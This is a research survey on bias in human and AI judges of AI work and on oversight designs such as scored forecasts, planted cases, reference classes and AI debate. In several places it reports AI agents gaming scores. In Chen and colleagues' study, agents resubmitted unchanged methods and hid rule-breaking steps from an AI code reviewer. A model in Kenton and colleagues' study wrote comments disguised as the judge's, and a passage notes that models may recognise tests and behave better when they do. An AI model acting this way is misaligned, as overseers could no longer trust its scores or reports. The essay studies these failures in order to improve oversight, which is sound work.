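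So the developers who expected the most from AI withheld the comparisons that could have shown whether they were right. The personnel manager had a similar problem, because the manager never saw how rejected applicants would have done. In METR's data, though, the missing cases probably hide a real benefit.

The developers seem to have been somewhat able to predict which tasks AI would speed up. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks.

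People report much larger gains from AI when nobody measures those gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suggests that they had in mind earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual productivity. If so, they behaved like the national security officials who became more cautious after reading about other people's overconfidence. But AI may also help less with the kind of work they do.

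Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but the count may not measure anything useful. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In the 2025 trial, developers took longer when they could use AI, but a line count would have shown a gain because they wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work.

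### How often safety researchers agree

Programmers can see whether their program works, but researchers who choose one study over another may never learn what the rejected study would have found. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models make such choices in AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

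| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another barely more often than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It rose to 68% only when researchers had discussed the proposals and were also strongly confident, a figure based on just 65 comparisons.

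Recordings of the discussions help explain the low agreement. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and settling these would take an experiment.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. Because these pairs are unusually clear cases, the 77% doesn't apply to research proposals in general.

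TASTE records which proposal a researcher preferred, not which would have led to better research. If most researchers overrate a fashionable technique, a model that shares their taste will score higher than one that correctly doubts the technique. The medical trials showed that assessors can agree about most patients and still be biased. Choosing between two proposals also can't reveal whether researchers are too generous to all of them. The low agreement before filtering is evidence of noise, but it is little help in judging whether researchers are biased.

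### How the models did

The best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Chance could explain that score. On 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin will usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 such people will score about 60% on average. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is better evidence of good judgment. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning effort, and it improved by as much when it scored proposals one at a time.

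The 60% and 77% figures also aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores, while each model judged alone.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Baig and colleagues asked both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the research question, but the models often rewarded proposals for answering it anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

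Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%. With so few pairs, a score below 50% can be bad luck, but it can also occur if a model consistently chose what the researchers disliked.

### The same proposals under a stricter instruction

A model's verdict can depend heavily on how someone asks for it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals drawn from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the results removed. Twelve models judged whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. The correct answers came from the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the full papers, excluding papers with middling scores. By this standard, 641 proposals (58%) were sound and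 458 were not.

The models judged every proposal twice, once under a standard instruction to give a structured assessment and once under a strict instruction to assume the proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| Instruction | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | All proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 92% | 84% |
| Strict | 20% | 36% | 29% |

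Since 58% of the proposals were sound, the models' approval rate was 26 percentage points too high under the standard instruction and 29 too low under the strict one. Yet they distinguished sound proposals from unsound ones about equally well, approving the sound ones more often by 18 points under the standard instruction and 16 under the strict one. A change of wording was enough to reverse the direction of what Ho and colleagues call an "optimism bias" under the standard instruction.

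The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 distinguished sound from unsound proposals better than any other model under the standard instruction, but rejected every proposal under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the strict instruction, which cut its approval rate for unsound proposals from 72% to 28%, and it still approved two-thirds of the sound ones.

The conference's reviewers had seen each study's results, so they may have marked some papers down for faults that the proposals did not reveal. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. Under the standard instruction, the models still approved 65% of those the researchers considered unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, and if these researchers disagree as much as those in TASTE did, some of the models' apparent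 mistakes may be the researchers' mistakes. The proposals came from papers that people had submitted, so the models' leniency isn't specific to AI work.

### When experiments return a score

AI systems have done much better at research when they could measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and revealing private information. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour and received a score.

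Because the agents worked to raise their scores, Chen and colleagues also used a test the agents never saw. The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures improved the model's behaviour on that test too. The methods selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that the best of so many noisy scores will be too high on average.

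Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. In others, an agent had hidden from the AI code reviewer a step that broke the rules, such as using test data. The 2.4% doesn't include any cheating that went undetected.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgment on problems where each attempt has a measurable result. Models designed experiments for eight machine-learning problems, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

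Models can therefore beat experts at research when experiments return a score, yet perform near chance when they have to predict which untested proposal experts prefer. Verification may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differ in other ways. The agents and Sherburn's models could learn from each result before trying again, while the models in TASTE had to choose without running anything. A low score on TASTE may also partly reflect disagreement with the researchers rather than bad judgment.

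High scores on standard tests don't guarantee that people will be satisfied with the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. So people don't always overrate AI work, although the employee standard is itself a human judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on user reactions, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what users want. These are impressions rather than measurements, but the work they describe would mislead a judge who trusts the grader.

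### How the predictions have fared

None of these studies had the same judges assess similar AI work with and without a reliable check. METR's 2025 trial comes closest. Developers found out how long every task took, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They never found out how much time AI had saved or added, and they got the direction of that effect wrong. This fits the idea that feedback matters. But the correlation shows only that they could tell long tasks from short ones, not that their forecasts were unbiased, so the two results can't be directly compared. The tasks also took only about two hours on average.

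The central prediction, that judges overrate AI work more as it gets longer and harder to check, therefore remains untested. The models in *SoundnessBench* were too lenient or too severe depending on their instructions, so hard-to-check work may not always get too much credit.

None of these studies randomly assigned judges a reason to want AI work to pass or fail, so the prediction that errors follow the judge's hopes is also untested. The strict instruction in *SoundnessBench* changed what the models should assume when in doubt, but didn't give them a stake in the answer.

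The 2025 trial gives some support to the prediction that bias persists despite experience, since its developers were nearly as wrong after using AI as before. But it had only 16 developers, and it didn't run the proposed test, which was to compare beginners with veterans who had never learned the true results.

Two studies also give some support to the prediction that agreement can conceal a bias. Developers, economists and machine-learning experts all wrongly expected AI to save time in the 2025 trial. Ten of the 12 models in *SoundnessBench* approved most of the unsound proposals under the standard instruction. The prediction requires unanimous verdicts to be less reliable on hard-to-check work than on easy-to-check work, but neither study tested this.

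Chen and colleagues' study fits the expectation that choosing the highest-scoring work will inflate its score, and some of their agents deliberately exploited this effect. The winning methods worked on the unseen tests, but Chen and colleagues don't say how much of the agents' lead over the human researchers was due to luck.

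## Which oversight designs shrink the bias when the truth arrives late?

A company that asks an AI agent to plan how to replace its billing software can't check the plan in an afternoon. But it will know in a year or two whether the new software works, and it can pay experts to check one such plan in twenty now. These late or partial results can correct a bias if someone collects them and compares them with what the judges thought.

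Psychologists, airports and finance ministries have tried several oversight designs to reduce bias when the truth arrives late. Some give judges more outcomes to learn from, while others make it harder for judges to interpret unclear outcomes however suits them. The best trials come from outside AI evaluation, so we mostly have to infer how well these designs would work on AI evaluators.

### Scoring forecasts

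In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events that will clearly happen or not happen by a set date, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) used the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes and so gives values twice as large as the version described earlier. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.50.

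Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that each of ten AI-written programs works, and seven of them do. The reviewer's average score is (7 × 0.02 + 3 × 1.62) ÷ 10 = 0.50, no better than answering 50% every time. A reviewer who said 70% for each program would score 0.42. The 0.08 difference is the penalty for overconfidence, and it equals twice the square of the 20-point gap between 90% and 70%. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting their honest probabilities.

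Mellers and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. The project paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy, but showed all forecasters their own scores and published the best ones. These were the average scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

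| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| "Superforecasters" | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained people working alone had 8% less error than untrained ones, and trained people in teams had 28% less. Training improved calibration in both years but did not remove overconfidence. When forecasters declared themselves certain in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. This fits with overconfidence being greater when the answer is further away, though Mellers and colleagues attribute it to people not updating old forecasts.

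*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments, and that the benefit lasted through each season of eight to ten months. But the experiment can't show how much the scoring itself helped, because everyone received scores. Benson and Önkal's experiment provides better evidence on the effect of scoring. People in it became better calibrated after seeing how often their 70% and 90% forecasts had come true.

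The superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, whom Mellers and colleagues put in five elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that they did not fall back towards the average in either of the next two years, as would be expected if luck had produced their first-year scores. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) also found that forecasting skill was consistent over time. It is less clear how much the elite teams added, because the project kept no comparable group of top forecasters working apart. Superforecasters also made 7.8 predictions per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

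AI evaluators could make similar forecasts, such as whether a company will have to withdraw an agent's code within six months, or whether another laboratory will reproduce an agent's result. Their employer could then show them how their probabilities compared with the outcomes. The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so its results are weak evidence about judgments that take a decade to check. Evaluators of a ten-year strategy could forecast whether it will meet its first-year milestones, but a strategy can meet those and still fail.

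### Planting cases with known answers

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The airport records whether screeners caught it, and they learn the result at once, which gives them regular feedback on a task that otherwise provides hardly any.

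Evaluators can also use planted cases to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose an evaluator plants 100 errors in a large body of AI-written code, and reviewers find 80 of them along with 40 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the code had 50 real errors and 10 remain. But if real errors are harder to find and reviewers catch only half of them, the code had 80 real errors and 40 remain.

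The second case can arise when planted errors look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 professional screeners and 600 planted images from a European airport. In about one image in six, the threat was oddly aligned, such as a bomb lying at an angle in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt were all straight. This flaw raised the detection rate by roughly 6.5 percentage points. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without it, the airport would have recorded a miss rate of 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Threats that seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe, were no easier to catch.

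The distortion was small, but it made the screeners look better than they were. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest planting threats in moderately cluttered bags, where the threats look more natural. Their experiment did not test whether practice on planted threats helps screeners find real ones.

Medical and forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples whose contents it knows. Staff who recognise a test can take extra care, so some testers disguise the samples. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) describes an American government study in which 13 laboratories received disguised urine samples. Some detected cocaine in every sample that contained it, while others missed it every time.

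A test that plants errors to check an AI judge should also include sound work. In *SoundnessBench*, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the strict instruction, so it would get a perfect score on a test containing only bad proposals. Planted items may be harder to disguise from AI judges than from people, since some models can recognise when they are being tested and may be more careful then.

### Starting from past projects

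Planners usually estimate the cost of a railway or bridge from the project's own details, which leaves out problems they can't foresee. Reference-class forecasting starts instead from what similar projects cost. Park (2021) describes the procedure in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. The planner chooses a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each went over or under budget, and decides where the new project belongs in that range.

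Suppose half the past projects overran by less than 30%, and 70% of them by less than 45%. A planner who has estimated £100 million should ask for £130 million to have an even chance of staying within budget, or £145 million to have a 70% chance. As with the statistical benchmarks for analysts' earnings forecasts, nobody has to work out why earlier estimates were too low.

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park compared later British transport projects with those in an earlier government review and with American projects whose planners had not used the method.

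| | Britain before | Britain after | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 50 | 39 | 68 |
| Average overrun | 38% | 5% | 8% |
| Intended chance of staying within budget | Not given | 50% | 70% |
| Share that stayed within budget | Not given | 62% | 53% |

American projects stayed within budget less often than British ones, even though their budgets included a larger safety margin. In Britain, most of the bias disappeared but a lot of noise remained, with individual projects ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. With that much scatter, the average of 5% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true average could easily be zero.

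However, nobody randomly assigned projects to the method. The earlier British review covered large public projects in general, and Park could not check its records because the government no longer held them. The comparison also leaves out cancelled projects, which may have been the worst. Among road projects alone, the difference between Britain and the United States was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

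A smaller overrun also doesn't always mean a cheaper project. If a bridge would have cost £130 million but has a budget of £145 million, its builders may find ways to spend the extra £15 million. The project then has no overrun, but taxpayers pay more. Planners may also lower their initial estimates if they expect someone to add 30% to them.

Researchers disagree about whether the method can correct deliberate underestimates. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought it into infrastructure planning, expected little benefit where politics was the main cause of low estimates. Daniel Kahneman, who helped develop the idea, told Park that it should work there too if an independent body checks the figures. Park thinks the British record supports Kahneman, but honest optimism and deliberate understatement can't be told apart in that record. Some critics, including Themsen (2019) in *The processes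 of public megaproject cost estimation*, consider the method inaccurate.

An AI evaluator could build a reference class from past claims of success. If agents reported finishing 200 similar tasks and a thorough audit later confirmed 120, the evaluator should start by giving the next such report a 60% chance of being true. Similarly, anyone who knew what share of the proposals in *SoundnessBench* were sound could have told that the models approved too many under the standard instruction, but not which approvals were wrong.

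The hard part of building a reference class is finding enough comparable cases with accurate records, which *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* calls the main challenge even in construction. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes how the British government has had to revise its own reference classes. AI changes faster than construction does, so a reference class built from METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down, would have been misleading within a year.

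### Fixing the criteria first

People who decide what counts as good work after seeing who did it or how it turned out can choose the standard that favours the answer they prefer. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to assess male and female applicants for jobs such as police chief. People rated the men's and women's strengths similarly, but tended to treat whatever strengths the man had as more important for the job. When they committed to their criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

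Later work has weakened part of this result. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues repeated the first experiment with many more people and found no overall shift in the criteria. Male evaluators slightly favoured women. They did not repeat the experiment in which people committed to criteria first, so their results don't show whether that remedy replicates.

The idea of committing to a standard before seeing results has better support from research on how people judge scientific evidence. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), parents and people who planned to have children saw studies comparing day care with care at home. The studies used different methods and reached opposite conclusions. People who saw the results first tended to prefer the method that supported what they already believed. When others had to say which method was more valid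 before seeing any results, their beliefs had no detectable influence on their ratings.

Tierney and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that people's existing beliefs had influenced their ratings, but their hopes had not. Participants who believed that home care was better but used or planned to use day care still favoured the studies that supported home care. So the experiment shows that commitment can stop people from reading evidence as support for their beliefs, but it didn't test whether commitment can restrain someone who badly wants a particular answer.

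Another form of blinding is to have people judge a study's method without knowing its results. This reduced political bias in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*.

Before an AI agent starts work, its evaluators could write down which tests it must pass, what score is enough, how many attempts it gets and how they will treat unclear results. Some agents in Chen and colleagues' study resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A rule that averaged the scores of all submissions of the same method would have made that pointless. Committing to criteria in advance prevents people from changing them to suit the result, but it doesn't fix bad criteria. A team that decides in advance to measure productivity in lines of code will still measure the wrong thing.

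### Rating separately before discussing

Judges who write down their ratings before they talk can't copy one another's mistakes, so more of their errors cancel out when the ratings are averaged. But people often judge better after talking. In the Good Judgment Project, people who worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts were more accurate than those who couldn't, and people who discussed their reasons in teams were more accurate still.

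Judges can record a rating alone, discuss it and then record a second one. The first ratings show how much the judges disagreed before the discussion, and the discussion can correct simple misunderstandings, such as the misread proposals in *TASTE*.

Agreement among reviewers is stronger evidence when each of them had separate evidence. Suppose five reviewers start out 50% sure that an AI-written proof is right, and each ends up 70% sure. If each checked a different part of the evidence and the parts are independent, the combined odds that the proof is right are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a 99% chance. If all five read the same summary, the chance is still 70%. Because separate evidence adds up in this way, the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts moved the average closer to 0% or 100%, but this adjustment is harmful if the forecasters share an error.

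Before publishing their hiring results, Tierney and colleagues asked 194 scientists to predict them. On average, the scientists expected male evaluators to favour men by 0.36 standard deviations, but these evaluators favoured women by 0.13. Averaging the predictions removed almost none of the error because 184 of the 194 scientists had expected discrimination against women. The scientists may have been right about real employers, since the experiment used an imaginary job and some participants may have guessed its purpose.

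But a surprising outcome is not always a sign of shared error. In September 2011, the Good Judgment Project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency of such clashes, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer, making the answer yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, we can't conclude from one bad score that the teams judged badly.

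In AI evaluation, adding reviewers helps most when each one checks something different. One might rerun the experiments, another might read the code, and a third might look for earlier work that contradicts the result.

### Answering for the process or for the result

Formal criteria may not be enough to reduce bias if evaluators don't have to explain how they used them. In *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy*, Castilla (2008) concluded that merit-based pay and promotion policies can increase bias when they come with little transparency or accountability.

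Accountability can also make judgment worse. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments. People tended to adopt their audience's view when they knew it, and to defend what they had already committed to. Accountability was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned of it before forming an opinion, and when the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and had not revealed its own view. Lerner and Tetlock also favoured holding people accountable for how they reached a judgment rather than for how it turned out.

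A later experiment produced partly conflicting results. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. Those who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their process, and their lead grew over time, but the process group was better at sharing useful knowledge. The tournament produced many clear outcomes within months, which may explain why accountability for results worked so well.

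When results are rare, people may learn too much from the last one. Mellers and Horowitz, in *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, describe how intelligence analysts become more willing to raise an alarm after being blamed for missing a threat, as with the attacks of September 11, 2001, and more willing to dismiss the signs after being blamed for a false alarm, as with Iraq's supposed weapons. Each failure then pushes the bias in the opposite direction without reducing it.

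An AI developer could ask evaluators to defend their reasoning to an examiner whose opinion of the system they don't know, and score the evaluators' forecasts once enough results are in. If the examiner is an executive who obviously wants to release the system, having to defend their reasoning could increase the evaluators' bias.

### A technique that disappointed

Intelligence agencies have long taught a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should stop analysts from only collecting support for their first idea.

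In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem whose correct probabilities were known. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also found that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who did not.

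One possible reason is that the grid discards information. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of patients with one disease and 30% of patients with another. The grid lists it as consistent with both, so it doesn't help choose between them, even though it should triple the odds of the first disease relative to the second. Similarly, an AI system's good behaviour in a safety test is consistent both with the system being safe and with it having recognised the test. An evaluator needs to estimate how likely that behaviour would be in each case.

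Simple arithmetic helped the analysts far more than the grid did. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts. Evaluators of AI systems could do the same with the probabilities they assign to competing explanations for a test result, though averaging would not remove any error they shared.

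### How the designs compare

The effects in this table are on different scales, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Design | Best evidence | Size of effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and teams for scored forecasters | Randomised tournament (Mellers and colleagues) | 8% less error from training alone and 28% from training plus teams, midway through second-year questions | Everyone received scores, and most answers came within months |
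| Planted cases | Experiment with 83 screeners (Riz à Porta and colleagues) | Benefit not measured; artificial-looking cases lowered the recorded miss rate from 12.8% to 11.7% | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| Reference classes | Comparison of large projects (Park) | Average overrun fell from 38% to 5% | Not randomised; needs similar past cases |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Experiment on judging studies (Ebersole) | Prior beliefs no longer had a detectable influence on ratings | The criteria may be wrong |
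| Separate ratings, then averaging | Intelligence analysts' probabilities (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami) | 61% less error, partly from making the probabilities add up | Keeps shared errors |
| Accountability | Randomised ten-month tournament (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues) | Answering for results beat answering for process | Needs many clear results; a known audience can add bias |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Randomised trial with fifty analysts (Dhami, Belton and Mandel) | No clear gain, and possibly more error | Ignores how strongly evidence favours one explanation |

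## Which oversight designs help when no one can check the answer?

Scored forecasts, planted errors and reference classes only work if someone knows the right answer in at least some cases. Nobody knows it for some AI work, such as assessing whether the next AI system is safe. Researchers have proposed several ways to judge such work, but they can only test whether a method leads judges to the right answer if they know that answer themselves.

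### Testing on questions that experts can check

Researchers usually pick questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in 2021 and called it "sandwiching", because the AI system's ability lies between the judges' and the experts'. Suppose non-experts get 60% of a set of medical questions right on their own and specialists get 90%. If a method raises the non-experts' score to 75%, it has closed half the gap. Researchers can also use a weaker AI model as the judge, or let the AI systems read a text that the judge can't see.

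Many of these experiments treat the experts' answers as the ground truth, so a mistake that all the experts share would count as correct. A method can therefore pass the test by bringing non-experts up to the experts' level, even if they also adopt the experts' biases.

### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers while a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Suppose one system argues that a 50,000-line program is secure, and the other points to a line that lets anyone log in without a password. The judge can check that line without reading the rest. Each system is rewarded for winning, which encourages it to point out the other's mistakes.

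The debate proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Whether this is true depends on the judge as well as the debaters. If a bias makes the judge find a false argument more convincing than its refutation, the dishonest debater wins.

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate worked better in two later studies, where only the debaters could read the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters. Judges got 84% of the questions right, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges got 88% right, compared with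 60% without help, and weaker AI judges got 76% instead of 48%.

In those experiments, an honest debater could quote the hidden text, so part of the gain came from giving judges facts they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. That is closer to the situation of a biased judge, who may have all the evidence and still misread it.

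Later experiments tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate between two AI systems, but fell by 1.3% after advice from a single AI.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half the judges started with a false belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The table shows how often judges chose the correct claim before and after reading the debate. The AI judges in the table had no instructions about what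 to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72% | 48% |

People who questioned a single adviser instead went from 51% to 49%. The advantage of debate is less certain than it looks from these figures. Judges who started at 41% would have reached 50% by tossing a coin, and with only about 80 to 90 people in each group, chance could explain the difference between the final scores of 58% and 49%. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add a second group, who read a debate before joining a group discussion. Together, the two groups got 61% right after the debate. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, so confidence was informative but too high if read as a probability.

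The AI judges probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less to gain. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate. When they gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Both changes are small, but they are consistent with a judge that reads evidence as support for what it already believes. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given a false belief, improved from 4% to 20%.

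### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They had a strong AI model solve programming and logic problems, while a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For three of the five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when it heard only from the model that wrote the solution. The critic made no difference for the other two pairs.

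The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. In the three successful pairs, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for right ones barely changed. So the critic mostly corrected a tendency to approve too much, the bias that evaluators of AI work have most reason to fear. A single criticism provided nearly all the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

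Debate may be more useful during training, when a model gets many chances to learn what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's scores are the reward. The judge was a weaker model, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. Without a critic, the model's scores kept rising after its answers had begun to get worse, because it had learned tricks such as adding comments written to look as if they came from the judge.

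When Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which matters more because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when the peak has passed and training should stop.

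But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. They think training with debate will usually teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They have not yet tested the method on tasks without clear answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound criticism from a persuasive one.

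### Debaters who exploit the judge

People are vulnerable to similar tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten the arguments of one side, sometimes the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes the other, without changing the facts of the story. The rewritten arguments were longer, used more jargon, contained logical fallacies or exploited first impressions. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten arguments (interval 2.9 to 14.2).

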